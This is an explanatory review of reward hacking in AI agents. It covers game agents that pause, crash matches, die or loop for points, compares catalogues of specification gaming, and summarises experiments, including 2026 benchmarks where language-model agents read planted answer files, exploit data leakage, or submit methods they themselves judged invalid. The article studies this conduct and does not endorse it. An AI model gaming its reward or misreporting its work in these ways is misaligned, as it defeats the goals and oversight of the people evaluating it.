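Murphy's program stalled to put off a loss. It looks ahead only a limited distance, so a loss beyond that distance doesn't affect its choice. Discounting can also encourage stalling. For an agent with γ = 0.99, delaying a 100-point penalty by 500 steps reduces its discounted size to about 0.66 points.

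The pause may also have brought a small reward. Murphy suggests that pausing in *Bubble Bobble* looked like modest progress because numbers such as the position in the background music kept rising. The program paused that game for about a thousand frames while it replaced its bad plans with new random ones. When it found a good plan, it resumed and killed three monsters. Pausing helped the program there, although it left the task in *Tetris* permanently unfinished.

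These examples come from individual runs and Murphy's explanations of them. They show what a planner can do when its objective leaves out lives or makes a paused game look acceptable. They provide little evidence of how often a reinforcement learning agent would learn the same behaviour.

### Crashing a match to avoid losing it

In *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games* (2008), Salge, Lipski and colleagues used evolved programs to search for flaws in *Rise of Atlantis*, a turn-based strategy game. They started with 128 programs, paired them at random and deleted the loser of each match. When 32 remained, they combined and mutated the survivors to produce a new generation.

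Several programs developed ways to crash the game. Salge and colleagues explain that a program was more likely to be deleted if it lost, so crashing gave it an advantage. Suppose a weak program wins 30 per cent of the matches it completes, and a crash eliminates neither side. If it learns to crash half its matches, its chance of surviving a match rises from 30 to 65 per cent. It then survives more often than a better player that wins 60 per cent of its matches and never crashes the game.

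In one method, the program starved a hero almost to death, which reduced how many people the hero could recruit. It then hired a troop, and the game calculated the unit's size as zero. When that unit lost a person, its count became −1. The game deleted only units whose count reached exactly zero, so this one couldn't die. It kept producing food and gold every turn, and it crashed the game when a battle began.

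Human testers were unlikely to find this bug, because players instinctively avoid starving their heroes. Why the method spread is less certain than why the game crashed. An immortal unit that produces food and gold could also help a program win, and the researchers don't separate that benefit from the benefit of crashing. Finding such bugs was one of the project's results, so the behaviour was useful to the designers even though they hadn't intended the programs to survive that way.

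### What a death buys

The arithmetic of negative rewards doesn't explain the deaths in *Road Runner* or *Q\*bert*. In the earlier pursuit game, crashing was attractive because it stopped future penalties. In these Atari games, the character returns and the agent can keep earning points. For a learning agent, the value of dying is then

Q(die) = r + γᵏV(respawn),

where r is any reward for the death, k is the number of steps until the character returns, and V(respawn) is the expected return from there with one life fewer. The second term is zero if death ends the episode, as it did in the pursuit game. If the character returns, dying can be worthwhile even when every reward in the game is positive.

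In *Road Runner*, dying returns the agent to easy reward, so the value of respawning, V(respawn), is high. In *Q\*bert*, the agent is also rewarded when it dies, because the enemy dies with it. The extra life keeps V(respawn) from falling, and the agent can do the same with the next enemy.

If Murphy's interpretation is right, the deaths in *Bubble Bobble* are a way of moving the character to the respawn point. Suppose the character's current position is worth 12 points and the respawn point is worth 20, after allowing for the lost life. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a 30-step delay before respawning, dying is worth 14.8 points, which is more than staying. With a 60-step delay, it is worth only 10.9. This fits Murphy's observation that his program wasted lives in games with a short wait, although his program searches ahead instead of using this formula.

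The *Tetris* pause and the crashed strategy matches are the clearest escapes from future losses, and neither requires a character to die. Negative rewards reasonably explain both if a game over or a lost match is penalized. Other explanations are possible, since the paused game may have looked like progress and the immortal troop brought resources.

Some agents die early without gaining anything by it. In *Seaquest*, another game in Chrabaszcz and colleagues' experiments, most runs produced agents that dived to the bottom of the sea and kept shooting left and right. They occasionally hit an enemy, but did not respond to their falling oxygen and soon died. The researchers attribute this behaviour to a poor policy that was easy to find and hard to improve, although on video the deaths could look deliberate.

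A remedy for one of these incentives can create another. Ending the training episode at every lost life sets V(respawn) to zero, which would remove the reason to die in *Road Runner* and leave the *Q\*bert* agent with only one reward for an enemy's death. Saunders and colleagues ended training episodes this way for their *Space Invaders* agent, though not as a remedy for farming. In a game with a penalty at every step, the same change would give the agent a new reason to die, because losing one life would stop the penalties.

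## Catalogues of unintended behaviour and how they compare

The *Road Runner* deaths, the paused *Tetris* game and the crashed strategy matches all appear in a list that Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, began in April 2018. Other writers often take their examples from it or from one of a few similar collections. The collections differ in what they include and in how carefully their compilers check entries. Compilers also copy entries from one another, so a case that appears in four collections may still have a single blog post as its only source.

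### What each collection admits

Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018) merged several lists into one spreadsheet and gave readers a form for submitting more examples. It covers only specification gaming, a category that Krakovna concedes is vague and limits to clear hacks as opposed to poor solutions. The *Seaquest* agents that ran out of oxygen wouldn't qualify, because they gained nothing by dying.

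The list started with 30 examples. It had about 50 when Krakovna looked back on it around the turn of 2020, and around 60 that April, according to Krakovna and colleagues. According to *specification gaming examples database*, a page about the list on the aggregator Longterm Wiki, it has hundreds, several times more than the two copies discussed below contain.

Krakovna estimated that she had spent about ten hours creating and maintaining the list, or twelve minutes per example. Other people had found the cases and written the summaries. She put the summaries in a common format, shortened or clarified some, and decided whether each case was specification gaming or merely surprising. Maintaining a list this way takes little time, but twelve minutes isn't long enough to check a summary against its source paper.

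One reader objected that "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system that knows what the user wants and defies it. Krakovna's definition doesn't require that, because it compares the behaviour with the designer's intent. The *CoastRunners* agent could fail that comparison without knowing what a race is.

Lehman and colleagues' *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers working on evolutionary algorithms, the family of methods behind the *Q\*bert* agents and the crashed strategy matches. Researchers had mostly shared such stories informally before. The paper includes surprises in general, not only failures. The writer Gwern Branwen keeps another list, under the heading "alternative examples", in an essay about a doubtful old story of a neural network and some tanks.

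The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI systems, and lists the *CoastRunners* boat as Incident 65. The case fits the database's format badly. The entry lists OpenAI as both the developer and the harmed party, and an automatic classifier labelled the timing "post-deployment", although the agent only ran in an experiment. The database groups later cases with the same cause, harm and system under the first one as "variants", which are the only cases it accepts without a report published elsewhere. Incident 65 has one report, OpenAI's own post. Counting the database's incidents would teach a reader little about reward farming, because an agent that loops in a laboratory rarely harms anyone.

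*AI Finds A Way* (August 2026) did the most checking. Of its 26 anecdotes, 16 are new accounts from the scientists involved. The other ten come from papers, interviews and posts, with some details clarified by writing to the people concerned. It focuses on behaviour that surprised researchers who were studying something else, and mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or threaten someone. It also includes successes, such as Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo. Of the twelve anecdotes in its chapter on reward hacking, three involve repeating a rewarded event (the boat, the StarCraft shields and the *Pokémon* flowers), and none involves ending an episode early.

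| Collection | Date | Entries | What gets in | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna's list | From April 2018 | 30 at first, 69 in a later copy | Literal success that defeats the designer's intent | Submitters, with one curator |
| Lehman and colleagues | 2018 | At least 14 | Surprises in digital evolution | The researchers involved |
| Branwen's list | By April 2018 | At least 10 | Documented cases of systems learning the wrong thing | Branwen |
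| AI Incident Database, entry 65 | Event of December 2016 | 1 | A reported harm | One outside report, with editors |
| *AI Finds A Way* | August 2026 | 26 | Surprises in unrelated research | The researchers involved, or published accounts |

The two minimum figures are the numbers of entries that trace back to each source in an older copy of Krakovna's list.

### How much of Krakovna's list is farming

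A GitHub page misleadingly titled *Goal Misgeneralisation* reproduces the specification gaming list with 69 entries. Its newest sources are from 2023, so the copy was made that year or later. *Specification Gaming Examples* is an earlier copy with 62 entries, none newer than 2021. This copy probably dates from around October 2022, because it links to a companion list of goal misgeneralisation cases for which DeepMind (2022) was inviting submissions that month.

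Both copies include the *Sonic* wall exploit. Neither includes the loops in *Cheese Cat-Astrophe* and *Blades of Vengeance*, although OpenAI published them within weeks of the *Sonic* clip. The 69-entry copy also lacks the StarCraft shields and the *NetHack* camping. Krakovna's own spreadsheet is a live document and may now include any of these, but the list was meant to be comprehensive, and they were missing from it for years.

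The count below applies the definitions used so far to the 69 entries. An entry counts as farming if the system is described as gaining or protecting its measured score by repeating a rewarded event, by dying, crashing or stopping, or by prolonging the run without progress, whether or not a bug makes this possible. Each entry is assigned one type, based on the source of the score if two fit. The *Q\*bert* agent that lures enemies off a platform dies every time, but it counts as repetition because its score comes from the repeated kills, which also earn it the extra lives.

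| Type | Count | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 12 | Bicycle; boat race; soccer; *Montezuma's Revenge* key; *Montezuma's Revenge* treasure room; *Elevator Action*; pinball; *Q\*bert* cliff; learned rewards in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pong* and *Private Eye* |
| Early ending | 3 | *Road Runner*; *Bubble Bobble*; crashed strategy game |
| Stalling | 2 | Paused *Tetris*; a board-game program that passes for ever |
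| Something else | 52 | Mostly simulator bugs, odd body shapes, fooled evaluators and language model failures |

Farming makes up 17 of the 69 entries, or about a quarter. Those 17 entries come from 14 sources, and 14 of the entries happened in video games.

Six of the entries under "something else" could belong in other categories. Three resemble stalling. A robot rewarded for staying on a track reversed along a straight stretch and avoided the curve ahead. A pancake-flipping robot, rewarded for the time its pancake spent off the ground, threw it as high as it could. In a hide-and-seek game, the hiders sometimes ran away endlessly. The *Q\*bert* agent that earned nearly a million points may have been repeating an event, but nobody knows which event earned the points. In a simulation of evolving creatures, one species lived by producing offspring and eating them, which is repetitive but has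 no separate reward to collect. A program for playing tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board ended the game early, but it did so by winning, because it made moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

Five of the 17 could also be excluded. The pinball agent may simply have played well, and the *Montezuma's Revenge* key may be a legitimate feature of the game. Three others involve a reward model, a program that learns from human judgements what to reward. In *Hero*, for example, the agent shot at a spider and narrowly missed, but the reward model still rewarded it. In the newer copy, the agent does this "repeatedly". The older copy doesn't use that word for *Hero* or for the matching entries for *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, so whether these three count as repetition depends on the copy.

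Farming could therefore account for anywhere from 12 to 23 entries, or 17 to 33 per cent. None of the nine entries found only in the newer copy is farming, and six of them concern language models. Branwen evidently considers the pattern common. In reply to a post by DIAMBRA_AIArena about a game exploit, he called pausing, running out the clock and looping a classic way to hack a reward function.

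### Flawed objectives and loose environments

*AI Finds A Way* separates flawed objectives, which usually need a new reward, from loose environments, which usually need a software fix. It calls the boundary between them "necessarily fuzzy".

The two Gym Retro loops look like examples of flawed objectives, but only if circling is legitimate play. The source of the points was not reported. If it was a fault like the one in the treasure room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the loops would belong under loose environments instead.

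The *Sonic* wall exploit looks like the opposite case, because distance was a reasonable reward and the wall should have been solid. But a researcher can't easily rewrite an old console game, and might instead withhold reward whenever the character is inside a wall. By the test of the remedy, the same behaviour would then count as a fault in the objective rather than in the game.

*AI Finds A Way* has the same difficulty classifying its own cases. The hiders ran away endlessly because the playing area had no edge. The researchers enclosed it and added a penalty for going outside, so the case could have gone in either half of the chapter, but the paper puts it under environments. In another case, StarCraft agents learned to run out of the zone where they controlled their units. The game's built-in player then took over and fought well enough to earn them reward. The researchers fixed this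 by changing the boundary, so the case falls under environments, but the paper notes that it would count as a flawed reward if they had penalised the agents for leaving.

A case from *NetHack* fits both categories even before anyone fixes the flaw. The task was to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. One agent reached a success rate of 40 per cent without leaving the first level. It hunted for a yellow mould, killed it and ate it, which made the character hallucinate. The monsters on the screen then kept changing appearance, and eventually one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The reward function checked only what was on the screen. The fault could lie in the check, which should have looked up the monster's true identity, or in the environment, which let a hallucination change the appearance that the check relied on.

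Classifying by remedy also fails when researchers change neither the score nor the game. For example, when the Go-Explore researchers ran into the treasure-room bug, they discarded the routes that used it.

Krakovna had earlier made a similar distinction when reviewing her list. She used "reward gaming" for cases where the designers had chosen the wrong reward, as in the boat race, and "reward tampering" for cases where the reward was right in principle but its implementation was faulty or open to interference, as in the million-point *Q\*bert* bug. Within months, Krakovna and colleagues were using "tampering" more narrowly. In their essay, it means that the agent alters the objective, for instance by taking over the computer that stores it, while simulator bugs come from mistaken assumptions about the task. They also count the training environment as part of the task specification, so an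 exploitable flaw in the environment is a specification error too. A commenter on the essay regrouped its three problems into two levels, placing the choice of task under design and the other two under implementation.

The division in *AI Finds A Way* still sorts the farming cases fairly clearly. In 14 of the 17 entries counted, the game worked normally but the agent was rewarded for the wrong thing. The treasure room and the crashed strategy matches depend on bugs. Nobody has settled which group the key in *Montezuma's Revenge* belongs to.

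### Bug or feature: the key in Montezuma's Revenge

In 2018 Tim Salimans and Richard Chen of OpenAI trained an agent to play *Montezuma's Revenge* from a single human demonstration. Krakovna's list describes the agent as exploiting an emulator fault that makes a key, which is worth points, reappear after it has been collected. The older copy of the list adds in brackets that this may be an intentional feature of the game and links to a discussion on the forum Hacker News, while the newer copy keeps the entry without the caveat.

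The newer copy gives the intended goal as maximising the score within the rules of the game, and the misspecified goal as maximising the score. The goals differ only in the words "within the rules", so the entry is valid only if the rules don't allow the key to come back, since otherwise the agent did exactly what its designers wanted.

The key's return has at least three possible explanations. The emulator may reproduce the console wrongly, in which case the key would not return on the original machine. The original program may contain a mistake, in which case it would. Or the programmer may have meant the key to return, perhaps so that a player who had wasted one could carry on. A test on the original hardware could distinguish an emulator error from the other two explanations, but those would look the same on the screen, so telling them apart would require the programmer's notes or memory.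 The search researchers who found the key-and-platform loop in the same game in 2026 treated the platform's reward as the bug and the return of the first room's key as ordinary. That makes an intended feature more plausible, though the list doesn't say whether it was the same key.

Even the programmer could confirm only what the game's designer intended, while the list's definition depends on what the person who set the agent's task intended. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when researchers use Atari games to test learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether the agent wins through a loophole, and finding one is even a good sign. Salimans and Chen were testing a learning algorithm, so they could consider the run a success even if it would worry someone who wants agents that play as people do. Krakovna and colleagues place surprising solutions on a spectrum from unwanted to brilliant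 and admit that they have no objective way to tell the two apart.

Most entries are easier to classify than this one. For example, no one disputes that circling in a lagoon is unintended behaviour in a boat race. But the difficulty is likely to recur whenever researchers use a game whose designers they can't ask about its intended goal, as is the case for most of the thousand games in Gym Retro.

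### Copies, errors and missing totals

In the older copy of Krakovna's list, 14 of the 62 entries trace back to Lehman and colleagues and 10 to Branwen. The list also includes six of the twelve reward-hacking anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way*, a paper that Krakovna and Joel Lehman both co-authored. The *CoastRunners* boat appears on the list, in the DeepMind essay, in the AI Incident Database and in *AI Finds A Way*, but all four accounts trace back to one post by OpenAI. A case's appearance in several collections therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence for it.

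Retelling also introduces mistakes. Both copies of the list say the bicycle agent circled the goal, but Randløv and Alstrøm reported that it circled the starting point. This matters to the explanation because a bicycle on a circle centred on the goal would never get closer to it. Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat's points as a shaping reward added along the track, but the points were the game's own score. The older copy's "suffocation" entry describes creatures that gained energy by suffocating themselves, while the newer copy's describes creatures that ate their young, in nearly the same words as another entry. Checking helps but doesn't catch everything. *AI Finds A Way* calls *CoastRunners* an Atari game, although it is a browser game that OpenAI ran on its Universe platform.

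A list also omits the figures that would show how common a behaviour is. Toromanoff and colleagues named five looping agents among their 61 Atari games, or about 8 per cent, which is close to a usable rate, at least for one algorithm. The list reduces these to a single entry about *Elevator Action*. Its entry for the million-point *Q\*bert* bug doesn't mention that the agent failed to trigger it in most of its test games. No collection records how many agents people trained without incident, so nobody can calculate a rate from the listed cases. The list's 69 entries, drawn from four decades of sources, would be compatible with reward hacking in one project out of three or one out of ten thousand.

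Before a case reaches a list, somebody also has to watch the agent or compare its reward with its real performance, find the result worth telling, and publish or submit it. Funny cases are more likely to be listed. Krakovna says her list caught on partly because it is fun to read about AI systems that cheat, and Kotaku ran the *Sonic* exploit under a headline about cheating. Publicity then brings in more cases. A comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Specification gaming examples in AI* reports a number of new submissions after a burst of attention.

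This could easily distort the count of farming. A burning boat that wins by going in circles makes a memorable video, while an agent that dies early looks as if it hasn't learned to play. If agents looped and ended episodes early equally often, but a loop were four times as likely to reach the list, the list would contain four loops for every early ending, which is the table's ratio of twelve to three. So we can't conclude from these figures that repetition is the more common failure.

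*AI Finds A Way* excludes staged tests, and so leaves out behaviour that researchers went looking for. This makes the remaining anecdotes more telling, but unlike most staged tests, they don't have a known number of trials.

Krakovna claimed less for her list than would be needed to count frequencies from it. She used it mainly to persuade people that the problem requires general solutions. She found that people shown one example tend to answer that the designer could just close that loophole. Fifty examples make this answer less convincing, because each loophole is obvious only in hindsight and the fifty have little in common. The argument depends on variety, which the list has even allowing for its duplicates and errors. It is weaker for farming than for reward hacking as a whole, because the 17 farming entries resemble one another much more closely than the other 52 do. A designer who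 has read a few of them knows to ask which events can be rewarded twice, what happens to the reward when the agent dies, and whether waiting reduces the reward.

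## Controlled experiments: what makes agents exploit a reward more or less

Experiments can measure how often agents exploit a reward, which a list of cases can't. Researchers train or test many agents on the same task, change one factor, and count how often the exploit appears. They have varied the size of the agent's network, the source of the reward, the difficulty of the task, and the wording of the instructions. Most of these experiments study reward hacking in general, but several of the observed exploits are reward farming.

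### Larger networks, lower true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed rewards, or proxies, in four simulators covering road traffic, an epidemic, the blood glucose of a patient with diabetes and the Atari shooting game *Riverraid*. They paired each proxy with a true reward, then trained agents on the proxy and used the true reward only to measure the result. They varied the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in an agent's neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

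| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell in larger networks | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
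| Epidemic | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Under four of the proxies, the true reward dropped suddenly at a particular network size, where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. A designer who tested only small networks and extrapolated the trend would have had no warning. Three of the four drops come from the traffic simulator, so they aren't independent.

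In one of the traffic tasks, cars join a highway from a ramp. The agent controls some of the cars, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The goal is a short average commute, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there.

An example with invented numbers shows why stopping on the ramp can increase the proxy reward. Suppose that 20 cars on the highway travel at 25 metres per second, or at 23 if they have to make room for one car that merges at 20. The average speed of all 21 cars is 22.9 if the car merges and 23.8 if it stops on the ramp. At these speeds, stopping gives the higher average whenever the highway has more than ten cars. The passenger on the ramp never gets home, but the stopped car has only a small effect on the average. This is stalling,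 since the agent makes no progress and keeps collecting reward for other drivers' speed.

It isn't clear why stalling would require a large network. A policy that brakes and stays put seems simpler than one that merges, so a small network could presumably represent it. Network size may have affected which policy training found more than which policies the agent could carry out, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

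*Riverraid* was a clearer case of stalling. The proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and penalized it for shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived much longer and scored points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. But some agents earned a high proxy reward by exploiting a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation keeps running. Pan and colleagues don't report how many agents did this, or whether they were the larger ones.

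The researchers also varied three measures of capability other than size. Longer training on *Riverraid*, under a reward that gave smooth movement too little weight, first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. Network size had no such effect with what appears to be the same proxy. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and reduced the true reward. In the epidemic simulator, more testing gave the agent better information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly.

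The epidemic and glucose results have little to do with farming. The larger epidemic networks imposed restrictions early, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. This would have been unpopular, but the proxy didn't include popularity. The larger glucose networks reduced a patient's health risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so a visit cost as much as about 4,200 units, and the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. A patient who could afford that treatment might well prefer it, so whether it counts as reward hacking depends on whose goal is the true one.

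Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward would not have caught most of these failures. Over 30 episodes per agent, the two rewards usually rose and fell together, even for agents that exploited the proxy. Automatic detection was also unreliable. Pan and colleagues tried to flag problematic agents by comparing each agent's choices with those of a trusted smaller agent. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a problematic agent above an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Every detector they reported scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five tasks.

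The researchers designed the flaws themselves, so the result of five failures out of nine doesn't measure how often ordinary rewards fail. The experiment adds to the case reports by showing that the same flawed reward can be harmless for one agent and harmful for a more capable one.

### Rewards tuned to one learner

Outside such experiments, designers usually adjust a reward until the agent they are training behaves as intended. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications on self-driving cars in detail. Researchers from eight of them explained how they had designed their rewards. In all eight cases, they had started with a weighted sum and changed its weights or terms by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. According to the survey, there was no known research on the consequences of this practice.

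In *The perils of trial-and-error reward design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues found that people can overfit a reward function to one learning algorithm, so that it works for the agent they tuned it on but fails for another.

The earlier example, with a small repeated reward and a single prize of 100 points, shows how this could lead to farming. A designer who tunes the reward with γ = 0.99 sees the agent finish, because finishing returns 60.5 and looping returns 19.4. If a colleague uses the same reward but trains with γ = 0.999, looping returns 199.4 and finishing returns 95.1, so the agent does better by looping. The designer's tests didn't cover this combination of reward and learner.

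Published papers often omit the details a reader would need to notice reward farming. Only one of the ten driving papers thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and time step length, all of which affect how much reward an agent can gain by farming.

### Rewards learned from people's choices

Designers can avoid writing a reward at all if people judge the agent's behaviour instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A reward model learned to assign a reward to each step so that the preferred clip had the higher total. If the totals are S₁ and S₂, the model predicts that a person will choose the first clip with probability

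P = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)).

People are expected to choose a clip with a total predicted reward of 2 over one with a total of 1 about 73 per cent of the time. The agent trains on the predicted rewards while people keep comparing new clips.

The method works for goals that have no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour. In the driving game *Enduro*, people tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, which unintentionally gave the agent useful shaping. It did better than an agent trained with a similar algorithm on the game's own score.

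The set-up also removed a reason to die early. A reward learned from equally long clips has no fixed zero, so it could easily make death attractive. Christiano and colleagues hid the endings from the agent, which meant that dying could no longer stop a run of penalties. The Atari games still restarted after a loss, but the learning algorithm treated everything as one continuous episode, and a simulated robot that fell over incurred a penalty instead of being reset. They hid the endings for a different reason: an ending gives the agent information about the task, and they wanted human judgement to be its only guide.

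Repetition is harder to remove this way. In the Atari experiments, the reward model's input was only the last four frames. If people like clips in which a boat hits a target, the model will reward the tenth hit as much as the first, because its input doesn't include the earlier hits. The people judging the clips can't see the repetition either, since a two-second clip is too short to show that the boat has been circling for a minute. Process reward models, which score each step of a language model's reasoning, may have a similar problem.

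Christiano and colleagues found that agents farmed a learned reward when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. In *Pong*, two players hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so they kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model captured only part of the true reward because the early clips showed different situations from those the agent reached later. A beginner at *Pong* misses most balls and rarely scores, so its clips contain plenty of evidence that losing is bad but little that winning is good. An agent trained on such a model has no reason to end a rally. Human error did not cause this, because a program answered the comparisons using the real score. The result comes from a comparison with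 few runs, and the researchers write only that it happened "sometimes".

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined such comparisons with recordings of expert play and tested the method on nine Atari games. The method reached superhuman scores on two of them without using the game's reward. It also produced the near-misses in Krakovna's list, such as shots in *Hero* that narrowly miss a spider but still earn reward. According to Pan and colleagues' summary, an agent that kept training against a frozen reward model in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* eventually got a high predicted reward but a low real score.

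An overvalued near-miss is an especially good event to farm. Suppose the reward model gives 1 point for hitting the spider and 0.8 for just missing it. The agent can collect the point for a hit only once, because a hit removes the spider, but it can miss repeatedly, and two misses earn 1.6 points. The game's own score rewards only the hit, so this loop exists only in the learned reward.

Continued feedback is the obvious remedy, since people who see the endless rally or the repeated miss can mark it down. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people have to give feedback during training, not just before it. With a learned reward, the designer doesn't have to foresee the loop, as they would when writing a reward by hand, but someone has to be watching when it appears, like the overseers who blocked fatal moves in *Road Runner*. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons less often as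 training went on, roughly halving the rate each time the number of steps doubled. This schedule suits a reward model that is nearly finished, but an agent that finds a new exploit late in training will get less feedback to correct it.

### A language model as the judge

*Motif* (2023) replaced the human judges with a language model in *NetHack*. The game describes events in short text messages, and the language model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, chose the more promising of two. It preferred a message about a staircase to "It's solid stone", because stairs suggest progress, but rated "It's solid stone" and an empty message equally. A reward model trained on these choices then rewarded the agent.

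The quality of this reward depends on what the language model has learned about the game. Another model, FLAN-T5 XXL, wrongly described *NetHack* as a first-person shooter when asked about it.

The agent in *AI Finds A Way* that reached 40 per cent success by hallucinating the Oracle was a Motif agent. The loophole was in the check for success, so better judgements about messages would not have closed it. This isn't farming, because the agent obtained a false success instead of repeating an event or delaying an ending. But it shows that a learned reward can leave a flaw in another part of the task untouched, and perhaps help an agent become skilled enough to exploit it.

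### Planted exploits and hard tasks

In 2026, researchers ran similar experiments on language-model agents, which act through tools such as commands for opening and editing files. The two benchmarks described here give an already trained model a goal, such as winning a game or raising a test score, and leave an exploit available. They don't train the model further, so the results show how models behave in use.

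*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) used text versions of games such as Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. The researchers gave the model a mock file system where they had planted a file with the answer, a bug in the game's code or, in two-player games, a file with the opponent's private instructions. Their software automatically records whether the model uses one of these, so the count doesn't depend on how a judge reads the transcript.

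Harder games led to more exploits. The researchers cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, raised the number of disks in Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffled the 15-puzzle more thoroughly. For most of the five models and most games, the share of runs with an exploit rose with each increase in difficulty. Each combination had only ten runs, so the individual figures are rough, but the direction was consistent.

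Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, found something similar in data analysis. They asked agents to write programs that predict a number or a label from 50 measurements, and scored the programs on a public test set. In one task, each row belongs to an entity such as a user or a device, and the number to predict is

y = signal from the measurements + offset of the entity + noise.

The offset is random, so a program can't learn to predict it as it can the signal. But the entities the program is scored on also appear in the training data, so it can look the offset up. The signal and the offset each account for 40 per cent of the variance, so a perfect program that doesn't look up offsets has a typical error of about 77 per cent of the standard deviation. Averaging the four training rows for each entity reduces this to about 50 per cent. The advantage disappears on a hidden test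 set with new entities, so the gap between the two scores reveals the shortcut.

A second task has near-copies of the test rows in the training data. In a third, the labels are coin flips, so any lasting score above 50 per cent on the public set comes from fitting that set. Seven agents each attempted 180 tasks, and two language models classified 57.1 per cent of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 70.7 per cent with 100 rows of data and 47.9 per cent with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data makes the genuine signal easier to learn, although the rate in the entity task did not follow this pattern.

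These results fit the pursuit game, in which crashing was worthwhile only while the chance of a catch was low. Similarly, a model gains more from reading the answer file when it has two guesses at a word than when it has six. The comparison is limited because the pursuit agent learned from its own returns, while these models did not.

They also complicate the finding that more capable agents exploit rewards more, because skill helps a model do the honest task as well as find an exploit. Roth and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the exploit, and models used the answer file less often when it was deeper in the file system. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 read the file in every run when their instructions gave its location and in no run when they had to look for it.

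Across the 12 models on their leaderboard, skill and exploitation show no simple relation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest win rate in games without exploits, 58.3 per cent, and used an exploit in 9.5 per cent of runs on average. Gemma 4 had the lowest win rate, 39.6 per cent, and a nearly identical exploit rate of 9.0 per cent. A low rate on one benchmark doesn't carry over to another either:

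| Model | Exploit rate, Roth and colleagues | Reward hacking, Prasad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.0% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | 62.2% |

Of these four models, one of the two with the lowest rates in the games has the highest rate in the data tasks. Kimi's low figure in the second column is partly an artefact, because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments.

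The definitions explain some of the difference. Roth and colleagues count only the use of something they planted, including when a model opens a planted file out of curiosity. Prasad and colleagues told their judges to include "ordinary optimization" that happens to produce a program with the telltale gap. A competent analyst might try a method that compares each row with its nearest neighbours without realising that the method was copying near-duplicates. The 57.1 per cent figure therefore measures how often results were misleading, and the rate of deliberate cheating could be much lower.

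### What a warning changes

Prasad and colleagues added a warning to the instructions for half of their tasks. The standard instructions already told agents to use the test labels only through the scoring program. The warning said that an improvement doesn't count if it appears to depend on leakage, duplication, overlapping entities or any other shortcut, and that agents should discard such a result and report the problem.

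Reward hacking fell from 60.2 per cent without the warning to 54.0 per cent with it. Much of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell by 8.9 percentage points. The other five models showed no statistically clear change, and one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had a higher rate with the warning.

The researchers paired runs that used the same model and data, one with the warning and one without. In 282 of the 552 pairs with clear verdicts, both runs reward hacked, and in 188 neither did. Only the run without the warning reward hacked in 55 pairs, and only the run with it did in the other 27.

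The warning had a larger effect on how agents described their work. Among pairs that were reward hacking both times, the share in which the agent called its own method invalid or questionable but submitted it anyway rose from 9.7 to 26.5 per cent. In a smaller follow-up, asking agents for an explicit verdict on the validity of each experiment didn't reduce reward hacking. Among runs that recorded an experiment, about 56 per cent were reward hacking with or without the request.

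Language models made all of these judgements. The two main judges agreed on 93.6 per cent of runs, and a third, from an unrelated model family, gave a similar total. People checked only 31 runs, mostly difficult ones, and each judge agreed with the human reviewers on 19 of the 25 that had a clear answer.

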